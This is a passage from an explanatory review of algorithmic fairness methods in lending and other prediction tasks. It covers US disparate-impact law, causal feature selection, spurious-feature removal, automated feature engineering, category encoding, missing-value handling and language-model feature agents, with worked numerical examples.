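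The plots show that whether a model is acceptable depends on the rule for choosing one. Gillis and colleagues interpret disparate impact as a rule that accepts any model that loses no more than a fixed amount of accuracy. A second rule requires a minimum reduction in disparity for each point of accuracy lost, such as one point. They base it on consumer protection law, which forbids practices that harm consumers more than they benefit them. In the Adult data, one model lost less than 1% of accuracy but reduced the gap by only 0.75 points, so it passes a lenient version of the first rule but fails the second. In the German data, some models nearly eliminated the gap but lost 4.5% of accuracy, so they fail the first rule but pass the second.

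In the mortgage data, one model was both fairer and more accurate than the starting model. But Gillis and colleagues deliberately started with a model inside the fairness–accuracy frontier, because they think lenders who look only at accuracy will usually end up with one. The searches also varied features, settings and training methods together, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from the features.

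Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lenders with few resources should start by comparing different types of model, which takes less work than trying many settings of one type. They apply this approach to US mortgage data from 2021. They also cite earlier work in which a different training method reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% without lowering accuracy. Zhao and Cochran's results also support comparing types of model, since machine learning improved accuracy and narrowed the racial gap more than bank data did. But changing the type of model will not always help, because in Blattner and Nelson's data flexible models had about the same accuracy gap between groups as simple ones.

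### Gains that vanish on new data

A developer who compares hundreds of models will find some that look fair by chance. Suppose 400 models all have a true approval gap of 10 percentage points, and each measured gap has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 4 points. If the lender adopts that model, the gap among new applicants will be about 10 points.

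Real models tested on the same people share much of their error, so luck usually has a smaller effect than this. It can still be serious in small datasets such as the German credit data, which cover only 1,000 borrowers. If the test data included 200 men and 100 women, and the model approved 70% of each, the measured gap would have a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Gillis and colleagues picked their examples using the same test data on which they measured every model, so some of the differences between models may not appear in new data.

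The simplest protection is to divide the data into three parts. The developer trains the models on the first part, chooses one using the second, and measures the chosen model once on the third. If the developer then chooses another model because the result is disappointing, the third part is no longer an independent test, because it has influenced the choice.

Relman Colfax also required reductions in disparity to be statistically significant. It tested this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the existing data and checking how much the result varies. Bootstrapping shows whether a difference between two models could be due to the particular people in the sample. It does not by itself correct for picking the best of several hundred models, so the developer still needs to test the chosen model on data that was not used to build or choose it.

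Ideally, the test data should come from a later period, because applicants and the economy change. Zhao and Cochran set aside three months of loans for their final test, but these months fell within the same year as the rest of the data. They chose this design to avoid the pandemic, and acknowledge that it limits what they can conclude about changing conditions. Their data also included only people who obtained credit, as did the data for the search at Upstart. A model that performs well on these people may do worse on applicants whom lenders used to refuse.

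### What US law requires

Two federal laws prohibit discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act covers housing-related loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all credit. Both forbid disparate treatment, which includes using race or a close proxy for it in a credit model. Group-specific thresholds are therefore legally risky. Neither law explicitly mentions disparate impact. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can sue over disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, but it has never decided whether they can under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate-impact claims under that act rest on lower-court decisions and on Regulation B, which implements it.

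Neither courts nor regulators have set a number for how much accuracy an alternative may lose. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective". The Department of Housing and Urban Development rejected that wording in its 2013 rule on the Fair Housing Act and asked only whether a less discriminatory practice could serve the lender's interests. Both sides of the dispute over Upstart's model could therefore find support in the law.

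In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order opposing disparate-impact liability. Gillis and colleagues think ending it would probably take an act of Congress for housing loans, but that a change to Regulation B might be enough for other credit. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed such a change. Under that proposal, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer give lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models for credit cards, car loans or student loans.

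State law can still give lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives, as the Earnest settlement shows. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, although seven exempt most lenders. Lenders that operate nationally may therefore continue to search for such alternatives, whatever federal regulators require.

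## Selecting features that do not carry group disadvantage

A lender can look for a less discriminatory model by dropping some features. Dropping only the sensitive attribute would leave its proxies in the data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model learns that people in one postal code often default. If most people there belong to one ethnic group, the model puts that group at a disadvantage even without data on ethnicity.

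### The cost of deleting proxies

Deleting the postal code as well would solve this problem, but the lender would also lose information that helps predict repayment. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups and knows only whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of a city. Of the 100 applicants in the north, 70 belong to group 1 and 30 to group 0, and 80% would repay. Of the 100 in the south, 30 belong to group 1 and 70 to group 0, and 40% would repay.

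To minimize errors, the lender accepts everyone in the north and no one in the south. It makes 60 errors, and the groups' selection rates differ by 40 percentage points. Without the postal code, it accepts all 200 applicants, because 60% of them would repay. The gap disappears, but errors rise to 80.

Deleting every proxy requires deciding what counts as one, which is far from obvious, according to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*. Nearly all the inputs that algorithms use correlate with race (*Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, 2020), so a strict rule would leave developers with almost nothing to use.

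A narrower rule would exclude a proxy only if its correlation with race results from past discrimination. Under this rule, criminal history would be suspect, because discriminatory policing may have given Black people longer records. Yet almost all tools that predict reoffending use criminal history, and most legal scholars accept this.

### Dropping only the sensitive attribute

Dropping only the sensitive attribute can widen or narrow a disparity. In a hiring example from the Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn't bliss*, a model used candidates' experience and gender. Removing gender lowered its accuracy from 77% to 74% and reduced the share of women among those it selected. This can happen when women have less experience than equally suitable men, because a model without gender cannot adjust for the difference. Race-blind diabetes models likewise cannot adjust for racial differences in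 risk.

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) reports more favorable results on two US census datasets and a Swiss dataset about unemployed people. Leaving out the sensitive attribute reduced selection-rate gaps by 15–80%, and any loss of accuracy was below 1%. In the census data, the reductions were generally smaller for race than for sex.

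One reason is that logistic regression, when given group membership as a feature, adds the same amount to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of everyone in a group. An adjustment that raises a probability from 90% to 95% also raises one from 50% to 68%, so it has the largest effect near the cut-off, where it changes decisions. Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with a model that used only education and sex to predict which New Yorkers earn at least $50,000. The model predicted this income for women with at least a master's degree and for men with at least an associate's degree. Removing sex from the features made the required degree the same for everyone and reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9%.

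Accuracy hardly changes because, as with the diabetes models, most of the affected decisions are close calls. For example, refusing rather than approving an applicant with a 52% chance of repaying adds only 0.04 errors on average.

The effect also appears with tree-based models. Austrian officials planned to use gender in a model for deciding which unemployed people to offer costly job training. Höltgen and Oliver built similar models with the Swiss data. Leaving gender out of a tree-based one narrowed the gap between men and women in its classifications from 4.4 to 1.6 percentage points, while the AUC fell only from 0.700 to 0.697.

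### Admissible features

Developers can also keep a proxy if group membership may legitimately affect the decision through it. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) call such features admissible in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, and give the length of a loan as an example. If one group prefers longer loans, and longer loans are less likely to be repaid, the resulting difference in approvals reflects applicants' own choices.

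Write M for the admissible features. Galhotra and colleagues count a model as fair if

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(M = m)) is the same for every group a

Here "do" means setting a value rather than observing it. If someone could change an applicant's group while holding the loan length fixed, the chance of approval would have to stay the same. Nobody can run this experiment, but under the method's assumptions, a condition that developers can check in ordinary data is sufficient:

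I(A; Ŷ | M) = 0

In other words, among people with the same admissible features, the decision reveals nothing about their group.

### How SeqSel and GrpSel choose features

Galhotra and colleagues' algorithm, SeqSel, starts with the admissible features and tests every other feature except the sensitive attribute in two steps. In the first step, it keeps a feature if it is independent of the sensitive attribute, either in the whole population or among people with the same values of some or all admissible features. In the second step, it keeps a feature that failed the first test if it is independent of the true outcome among people with the same values of the admissible features and the features kept in the first step. The best possible classifier would not use such a feature, so the group information in it should do no harm. SeqSel drops the features that fail both tests.

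Suppose a lender treats loan length as admissible. In group 1, 80 of 100 applicants want a short loan and 20 want a long one. In group 0, 40 of 100 want a short loan and 60 want a long one. In both groups, applicants offer collateral for 25% of short loans and 75% of long ones. Collateral is therefore more common in group 0 (55%, compared with 35% in group 1), but equally common in both groups among loans of the same length. The table adds three more features.

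| Feature | Relation to group | Relation to repayment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | Differs between groups | Predicts it | Kept as admissible |
| Collateral | Differs, but not among loans of the same length | Predicts it | Kept in step one |
| Recent missed payments | None | Predicts it | Kept in step one |
| Phone brand | Differs at every loan length | None, given the features above | Kept in step two |
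| Postal code | Differs at every loan length | Still predicts it, given the features above | Dropped |

The selected features can still produce unequal approvals. If the model accepts 90% of applicants for short loans and 60% of applicants for long ones, it accepts 84% of group 1 and 72% of group 0. The gap of 12 percentage points comes entirely from loan length, so the model counts as fair under the method.

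SeqSel tests features one at a time. A second version, GrpSel, tests a whole set of features together. If the set passes, GrpSel keeps all of it. If not, GrpSel splits the set in half at random and tests each half the same way. With 64 features, one of which is a proxy, GrpSel finds the proxy in 13 tests, while SeqSel needs 64. The saving shrinks as the number of proxies grows.

### Results on four datasets

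Galhotra and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. One of them, MEPS, is a survey of medical spending used to predict hospital visits. They tested MEPS first with an arthritis diagnosis as the only admissible feature, then with mental health added. The table gives the conditional mutual information, which measures how strongly the recorded outcome and the model's decision each depend on the sensitive attribute among people with the same admissible features.

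| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Recorded outcome | Model's decision | Tests, SeqSel → GrpSel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, one admissible feature | Race | 0.015 | 0 | 343 → 247 |
| MEPS, two admissible features | Race | 0.014 | 0 | 420 → 390 |
| German Credit | Age | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 → 81 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.01 | 0 | 257 → 83 |
| Adult | Gender | 0.03 | 0.01 | 125 → 23 |

A model with every feature was the most accurate but had the largest error-rate gaps. A model with only the admissible features was fairer but much less accurate. SeqSel and GrpSel were slightly less accurate than the first model and nearly as fair as the second. They therefore improve accuracy without adding unfairness only relative to the second model. Removing the features that best predicted the sensitive attribute worked less well because it missed some proxies.

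On COMPAS, the method met its own causal criterion, but error-rate gaps remained. The admissible features were age, the number of prior convictions and the severity of the charge. Galhotra and colleagues found that an admissible feature was correlated with race, so the model could treat the groups differently through it. The 12-point gap in the loan example shows that meeting the criterion does not guarantee fairness between groups when their admissible features differ, although the researchers describe it as implying such fairness.

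### What the method assumes

Someone has to decide which features are admissible before the method is applied, and that choice can determine much of the result. In the Adult data, Galhotra and colleagues treated occupation, education, age and weekly working hours as admissible. Someone who thinks that discrimination affects which jobs women get would not treat occupation as admissible, and the method would then select different features. The same applies to prior convictions if policing is discriminatory.

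The guarantee also depends on faithfulness, the assumption that two variables are independent only if the causal structure makes them so, not because separate effects happen to cancel out. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each true of half the people in both groups, but the answers always match in group 1 and always differ in group 0. Each feature passes the first step by itself, yet together they determine everyone's group. Faithfulness assumes that such cases don't arise, but they can occur in real data.

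Even if faithfulness holds, the tests can give wrong results. Galhotra and colleagues dropped a feature if its p-value was below 0.01, so about 1 in 100 harmless features should fail the test by chance. In synthetic data with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 features and GrpSel fewer than 5.

Missing a proxy is the more serious error, because a feature can pass the test simply for lack of data. Suppose a feature is true of 50% of one group and 44% of the other. With 400 people in each group, or 800 in total as in the German training data, a standard test at the same threshold would miss the difference about 80% of the time.

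The second step is also safe only if the classifier is the best possible one. A real classifier may give weight to a feature that adds no predictive value, so that its predictions reflect the group information the feature carries. In the experiments, several features from the second step did influence the predictions. Dropping them would be safer, and with enough data it should not reduce accuracy. *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023) supports this. Removing features that added a lot of bias but little predictive value, such as sex and activities in one dataset, often improved both fairness and performance.

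### How removing a redundant feature can reduce accuracy

With limited data, even a feature that adds no information can affect accuracy. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) studied models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and training tends to produce the set with the smallest sum of squares. Removing a feature changes which set that is.

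Suppose that three core features fully determine the outcome, and that a fourth, spurious feature s is a combination of them:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The spurious feature contains nothing that the core features do not. Now suppose that the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so that s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 for z₁ and 0 for the others. With s, the model can instead give a weight of 1 to both z₁ and s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Because s depends on all three core features, this model in effect predicts

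z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The model with s happens to have the right weight for z₂, but its weight for z₃ is badly wrong. For a person with z₁ = z₂ = 1 and z₃ = 0, the true value is 4. The model with s predicts 4 and the model without it predicts 2. For a person with z₁ = z₃ = 1 and z₂ = 0, the true value is also 4, but the model with s predicts 0 and the model without it predicts 2. Removing s therefore makes predictions less accurate for groups whose members vary mainly in z₂ and more accurate for groups whose members vary mainly in z₃.

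Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature is not guaranteed to help, whatever the feature's relationship to the outcome, even if the two are independent in both the training and test data. The effect of removing it also depends on how the core features vary in each group.

They tested this on photos of celebrities, using a neural network to predict who was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. The models trained on only 1,000 labeled photos.

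| People in the photos | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature reduced the difference between the best and worst groups from 62 to 26 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy by one point. Many people would accept that trade-off.

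Another experiment shows how a smaller gap can hide a serious loss. The task was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, and Khani and Liang removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese". Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among toxic comments, the largest difference in accuracy between identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points, and among harmless comments it fell from 20.5 to 1.8 points. For harmless comments containing the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points. For toxic comments containing it, accuracy fell by 40 points, so the fairer model missed far more abuse. (Some of the labels were themselves biased. For instance, a comment that merely called a user gay counted as toxic.)

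Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair color from a model that predicted whether people wore lipstick, the model still used earrings, and its accuracy for people who wore earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. A developer who deletes the most obvious proxy may therefore strengthen the effect of the others.

More training data reduces these problems because it leaves less freedom in choosing the weights. In an experiment with images of digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Unlabeled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the full model to label 50,000 more photos, then trained a model without the earrings feature on both sets of labels. This model recovered most of the lost overall accuracy (reaching 83.2%) and kept nearly all of the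 gain for the worst-off group, people with earrings only (58.7%). The same technique helped much less with toxic comments.

### Standard selection methods can shift disparity either way

Most developers select features to improve prediction, without considering groups. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how these selection methods affect disparity when the data change slightly. Zhang and Harman had found that larger feature sets improve fairness, which suggests that selecting fewer features should usually worsen it.

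Monjezi and colleagues inferred causal graphs from each of six datasets. The direction of a causal link is often unclear from the data. In the Adult data, for example, the link between gender and occupation could run either way. The researchers generated new datasets from the competing graphs, or from the same graph with slightly different link strengths, and discarded records that looked unlike the real ones. They then searched for pairs of similar datasets in which the same practice had opposite effects.

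They tested three standard methods. One keeps a fixed number of the features most strongly associated with the outcome, another keeps every feature that passes a significance test, and the last keeps only the top 10% of features. The table shows how each changed the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, in the two datasets of each pair. This gap has the same size as the gap in false negative rates. All the models are logistic regressions. (The paper gives conflicting figures for the sixth dataset, Bank.)

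| Original dataset | Fixed number | Significance test | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +23 / −8 | +10 / −1 | +29 / −44 |
| COMPAS | +6 / −4 | +5 / −3 | +8 / −7 |
| Law School | +5 / −3 | 0 / 0 | +6 / −2 |
| Student | +1 / −2 | +3 / −2 | +2 / −3 |
| Heart Disease | +10 / −14 | +10 / −14 | +6 / −33 |

The method that keeps the top 10% of features produces the largest changes, but it leaves only about one of the ten features in the Adult data. Where it narrowed the gap by 44 points, the F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure of how well a model identifies people with the outcome) fell by 0.5, so the smaller gap is no improvement.

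Because the search looked for the most contradictory pairs, these figures show extreme rather than typical results. On the original datasets, the three methods changed the gap by −2 to +5 points. They widened it in 10 of 18 cases and narrowed it in only 2, which fits Zhang and Harman's finding. Dropping the sensitive attribute narrowed the gap by 2 to 9 points in five of the six original datasets and widened it by 5 points in the sixth, Heart Disease, which covers only 297 patients.

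Galhotra and colleagues' method did better in a similar test on synthetic data. When they varied how strongly the sensitive attribute affected the outcome, the error-rate gap stayed at zero, while it grew by up to 15% with methods that modify the training data. But they didn't vary the direction of the causal links. Listing the admissible features already requires a judgment about direction, such as whether gender influences occupation or the reverse, and no test of independence will correct that judgment if it is wrong.

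## Constructing and coding features from existing columns

Dropping a proxy also discards whatever useful information it contains. Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan (2021), in *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to keep some of that information by building new columns from the old ones. Recoded columns add no information for the best possible classifier, but they may help a simpler model. Their system, FairExp, defaults to logistic regression, which cannot form products or group averages by itself.

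### How FairExp works

The user first names the sensitive attribute and any inadmissible features, which are features through which group membership should not affect the decision. In the Adult data, the sensitive attribute is sex and the inadmissible feature is marital status. The dataset reports household income for married people and contains more married men than married women, so marital status favors men.

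FairExp then builds candidate features. It can add or multiply columns, take logarithms, and sort numbers into bands. It can also group people by one column and give everyone in a group the average, minimum, maximum or standard deviation of another column. For example, it can give each borrower the average age of all borrowers with the same number of loans.

To keep features simple, FairExp limits their length. Each original column counts as 1 and each operation adds 1, so the logarithm of income has length 2, and the average of one column grouped by another has length 3. The default limit is 4. FairExp skips algebraic duplicates, such as b + a when it already has a + b, but the 21 columns of the German Credit data still produce about 7,500 candidates.

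The search has two phases. In the first, FairExp goes through the candidates from shortest to longest and adds each one that raises the F1 score on validation data. This score combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After adding a feature, FairExp removes any earlier features that now lower the score. In the second phase, it removes features one at a time if this improves fairness, and puts a feature back if that improves fairness further. From all the feature sets it has tried, it keeps those on the Pareto frontier and picks the one with the highest weighted average of F1 and fairness. Users can set the weights, which are equal by default.

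The measure of fairness is the ratio of observational discrimination (ROD), which compares the odds of a positive decision between groups among people with the same admissible features, M:

ROD = [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, M = m) × P(Ŷ = 0 | A = 1, M = m)] / [P(Ŷ = 0 | A = 0, M = m) × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, M = m)]

If a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the odds of approval are 1.5 and 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Salazar and colleagues convert the ratio's distance from 1, which means no difference, into a score on which 100 is best. Like the criterion behind SeqSel, this score does not count any gap that comes from the admissible features.

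### Does FairExp beat dropping columns?

The table compares three sets of features: all the original columns, the original columns without the sensitive and inadmissible ones, and the set FairExp selected. Each figure is an average over five splits of the data, followed by the standard deviation.

| | All columns | Columns dropped | FairExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, F1 | 68 ± 1 | 61 ± 1 | 64 ± 3 |
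| Adult, ROD score | 22 ± 5 | 87 ± 4 | 81 ± 29 |
| COMPAS, F1 | 66 ± 3 | 66 ± 3 | 67 ± 2 |
| COMPAS, ROD score | 52 ± 8 | 89 ± 2 | 91 ± 4 |
| German Credit, F1 | 78 ± 3 | 78 ± 4 | 81 ± 3 |
| German Credit, ROD score | 70 ± 12 | 83 ± 18 | 100 ± 0 |

Compared with using every column, FairExp improved fairness on all three datasets and lowered F1 only on Adult. But dropping columns alone achieved most of this. FairExp's F1 was 1 to 3 points higher than that of dropping columns, a difference about the size of the standard deviations. On Adult, a ROD score of 81 ± 29 means the model must have been much less fair in at least one of the five splits. Elsewhere in the paper, FairExp has an F1 of 60 or 62 on Adult with what appear to be the same settings, and 60 is no better than the 61 from dropping columns.

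F1 is a poor measure of accuracy on German Credit, the dataset where FairExp's result looks like the clearest success. About 70% of the borrowers are good risks, so a lender who accepted everyone would have 70% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 82. FairExp's F1 of 81 therefore does not show that its model can tell good borrowers from bad ones.

FairExp is also slow: it took about 45 hours on Adult, compared with 9 seconds for dropping columns. Reweighting the training records also took 9 seconds and reached an F1 of 63 and a ROD score of 85. On COMPAS, reweighting had a ROD score of only 4, but it scored 85 on demographic parity, compared with 46 for FairExp (100 is again best). Which model is fairer on COMPAS depends on whether differences due to age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge count as unfair.

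In a separate test, Salazar and colleagues kept only numeric and ordered columns, because two rival methods require them. On the Adult dataset, this left FairExp with little more than age and education to combine. It had the highest F1 (57) of the four methods tested but the lowest ROD score (32).

Allowing longer features also restored some of the trade-off. As the length limit on Adult rose from 1 to 4, F1 increased from 44 to 62 while the ROD score fell from 98 to 91. A limit of 5 would have taken more than a week to run. The ROD score also depended on the type of model. In the same test, logistic regression scored 91 on Adult and 78 on COMPAS, while gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, scored 64 and 41. Salazar and colleagues suggest that gradient boosting does worse because it selects features again during training, purely for accuracy.

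### What a group average can hide

One feature that FairExp chose for the Adult dataset groups people by marital status and calculates how much local government employment varies within each group. Its average is 0.24 for both women and men with lower incomes, and 0.25 for both women and men with higher incomes. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the feature extracts unbiased information from a biased column.

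A feature that replaces marital status with a number can have the same average for men and women and still reveal a person's sex. Everyone with the same marital status gets the same number, so if no two statuses share a number, anyone can work out a person's marital status from it. Suppose that widowed people get 0.20, married people 0.24 and single people 0.28. If all the men are married, and half of the women are widowed and half single, both sexes average 0.24. Yet anyone could tell a person's sex from the number, and a model that accepts people above 0.26 would accept half of the women and none of the men.

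One feature that FairExp built for German Credit groups borrowers by their number of existing credits and calculates the share of each group that is older than average. It therefore estimates how likely each borrower is to be older than average, and age is the sensitive attribute. A model could use this feature to offset or reproduce a disparity between age groups.

Salazar and colleagues also tested a version of FairExp that uses SeqSel to screen out features that reveal group membership. Its ROD score was higher on Adult (85) but lower on COMPAS (78) and German Credit (67), with standard deviations above 20 on the last two.

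Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, ran 37 existing machine learning pipelines with and without individual steps and compared the predictions. This shows which step changed the disparity, which comparing whole sets of features does not. In one pipeline for German Credit, a feature selection step changed the prediction from good to bad credit risk for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. This narrowed the gap between the sexes only by rejecting more people. Biswas and Rajan also found that creating or transforming features, for instance by sorting ages into bands, can have a large and often harmful effect on fairness.

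### Merging categories

Age bands are an example of merging, which simplifies a model by treating different people as the same. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that a model simplified by merging can be changed to improve both its accuracy and the share of places that go to a disadvantaged group.

Suppose a college receives 100 applications from a disadvantaged group, D, and 100 from another group. Applicants with the same grade are equally likely to graduate, regardless of group.

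| Grade | Chance of graduating | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 60 | 20 |
| Medium | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| Low | 20% | 20 | 60 |

The college has 60 places. For simplicity, it merges high and medium grades into a "pass" and fills the places at random from the 120 students who passed. On average it admits 40 from A and 20 from D, and 48 of them graduate.

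The merged category doesn't distinguish the 20 applicants in D with high grades from the others who passed. The college could admit those 20 first and draw the other 40 students from the remaining 100 who passed. It would then admit 32 from A and 28 from D, and about 49 would graduate. This rule is better for group D and slightly more accurate.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some such improvement exists for every rule that merges people in this way. The improved rule does at least as well on both counts for any number of places, and better on both for some number. The proof assumes that group membership makes no difference once all the features are known, and that the ratio of group A to group D applicants rises with each step up in merit. In the example, this ratio is one third for low grades, one for medium grades and three for high grades.

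The theorem does not mean that finer categories always reduce disparity. If the college used full grades for everyone, it would admit 60 of the 80 students with high grades, 45 from A and 15 from D, and 54 of those admitted would graduate. Accuracy would rise, but D would get fewer places than under the pass rule. The rule that both raises accuracy and reduces disparity examines members of D more closely, which a US lender could not lawfully do on the basis of race. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that disadvantage can also be geographic or educational, and that admissions offices routinely take these forms into account.

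Merging can also create a reason to discriminate. Among applicants who passed, 82.5% in group A would graduate, compared with 75% in group D. A college that sees only the pass and wants as many graduates as possible would therefore give all 60 places to group A. If the college saw full grades, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its predictions.

Something similar may have happened when some US localities stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, in which racial gaps in callbacks grew after these policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race once they could no longer see the record.

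The model assumes that the college knows the true graduation rate for each grade. In practice, the college has to estimate these rates, and merging small categories makes the estimates more stable, as in the earlier example of rare job titles. Merging is therefore easier to justify when categories are small and have similar outcomes than when it only makes a model shorter.

### Turning categories into numbers

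Most models need categorical features, such as job title or ethnicity, to be coded as numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category its own yes-or-no column. Target encoding uses a single column, replacing each category with the average outcome of its members in the training data.

Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, illustrate target encoding with five people from the COMPAS data. The only African-American person has the outcome, as does one of the three Caucasians, while the only Hispanic person does not. The encoded values are therefore 1, 1/3 and 0, and two of them simply copy one person's outcome. Smoothing reduces this problem by pulling small categories toward the overall average:

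encoded value = n/(n + m) × category average + m/(n + m) × overall average

Here n is the number of people in the category, and the developer chooses m. With m = 4, the three values become 0.52, 0.37 and 0.32. Alternatively, the developer can add random noise to the encoded values during training, so that the model relies on them less.

Smoothing reduces errors caused by small categories, but it doesn't remove real differences between large ones. A model whose only feature is ethnicity may still predict "yes" for everyone in one group and "no" for everyone in another, no matter how the developer codes ethnicity, like the earlier lender that knew only each applicant's group.

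In their main experiment, Mougan and colleagues predicted whether COMPAS had rated a defendant as medium or high risk, rather than whether the defendant reoffended. Including ethnicity raised the AUC for all three model types tested but widened the gaps between groups, in some cases about tenfold. With target encoding and logistic regression, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 removed most of the widening and lowered the AUC only slightly. More noise reduced the AUC further without narrowing the gaps much more.

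Mougan and colleagues conclude that one-hot encoding discriminates more than target encoding. But without noise or smoothing, target encoding performed about the same as one-hot encoding, so the benefit comes from weakening the information about ethnicity. With enough noise, the model often behaved as if it had no access to ethnicity. The noise also lowered the AUC sharply for Asian and Native American defendants, two groups that each make up less than 1% of the data, but only a little for African-American defendants, who make up 44%. Smoothing made almost no difference to gradient boosting, which mainly uses the order of the values.

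Developers sometimes combine two categorical columns into one to improve predictions. Mougan and colleagues combined ethnicity and marital status into a column with 46 categories. The largest gap in true positive rates was 0.015 between ethnic groups and 0.08 between marital statuses, but 0.16 between the combined groups. The models behind these figures did not receive these attributes, so the gap grew because the comparison covered more and smaller groups, not because of the new column. Some of the increase may be chance. Adding the column with either encoding widened the largest gap further, but noise or smoothing could reduce it to about its level without the column.

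### Keeping track of missing values

Many models cannot handle empty entries, so developers often impute them, which means filling them in with a value such as the column's average. Imputation erases the fact that the value was missing. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) shows that this loss can be serious because missing entries often carry information. For instance, people with alcohol problems may be more likely to skip survey questions about drinking.

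Suppose a survey asks 100 patients whether they drink weekly. Forty say yes, 40 say no and 20 skip the question. All 20 who skip it are dependent on alcohol, and none of the others are. If the developer records every skipped answer as yes, or every one as no, the 20 dependent patients become indistinguishable from 40 who are not. The best model then predicts that nobody is dependent and makes 20 errors. Adding a column that records who skipped the question lets the model classify every patient correctly.

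Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any share a below one third, there are data on which every imputation method lowers the best accuracy achievable under an equalized odds limit by at least a. In the example, a is 20%. More training data or a more flexible model cannot recover the loss. The theorem does not show how common such data are.

The simplest remedy is to add a yes-or-no column for each feature showing whether its value is missing, and to fill the gap with zero. A linear model then in effect learns the best value to fill in. If it gives income in thousands of dollars a weight of 0.02 and the missing-income column a weight of 0.6, a missing income counts the same as an income of 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, or $30,000. Feng and colleagues also tested a method that changes the other features' weights when one is missing, and another that trains separate models for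 people with different patterns of missing values.

They combined these methods with existing fairness techniques and tested them on the COMPAS and Adult data, deleting entries in three ways. When the deletions were purely random or depended only on recorded values, the new methods did about as well as imputation. When the deletions depended on the missing values themselves, recording which values were missing gave clearly better results, especially for accuracy.

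A third dataset, a study of more than 23,000 US high school students, had real missing values. The education of a student's second caregiver was missing for 35.5% of White and Asian students and 51.0% of students from other groups. Feng and colleagues used the dataset to predict ninth-grade math scores. With one fairness technique, all three methods beat imputation. With another, the extra columns helped only slightly, and adjusting the weights gave the highest accuracy but made the model less fair.

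These results concern models that operate under a fairness constraint. Without one, a column that records missing values could act as a proxy for group membership, because values are missing more often in some groups. Such a column may also reward people for hiding information. In the income example, anyone who earns less than $30,000 would get a better score by leaving the question blank.

### Features made by language-model agents

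Language models can now write the code that builds and selects features, so a developer no longer has to specify every transformation. These systems usually keep the features that improve accuracy. *Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes a system in which several agents propose new columns and test them on a downstream model. Its developers warn that this test may favor columns that correlate with sensitive attributes. They recommend marking protected attributes explicitly and auditing the results for fairness.

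*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web application in which a language model examines a dataset and suggests which attributes are sensitive. The system codes categories, fills in missing values and applies a standard fairness method, such as reweighting the training data or adding a constraint. It then adjusts the model's settings until the disparity is close to a limit the user has chosen.

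Dai and colleagues tested FairAgent with five language models and a disparity limit of 0.05. With constrained training on the Adult data, accuracy was 84.2–84.4% under demographic parity and 85.0–85.1% under equalized odds, and the disparities were between 0.047 and 0.055. Results varied little between language models, which suggests that they were mainly due to the standard fairness method. The experiments show that FairAgent can keep disparity near a target, but they don't show whether its features helped. Testing that would require comparing FairAgent's columns with the original ones under the same fairness method.

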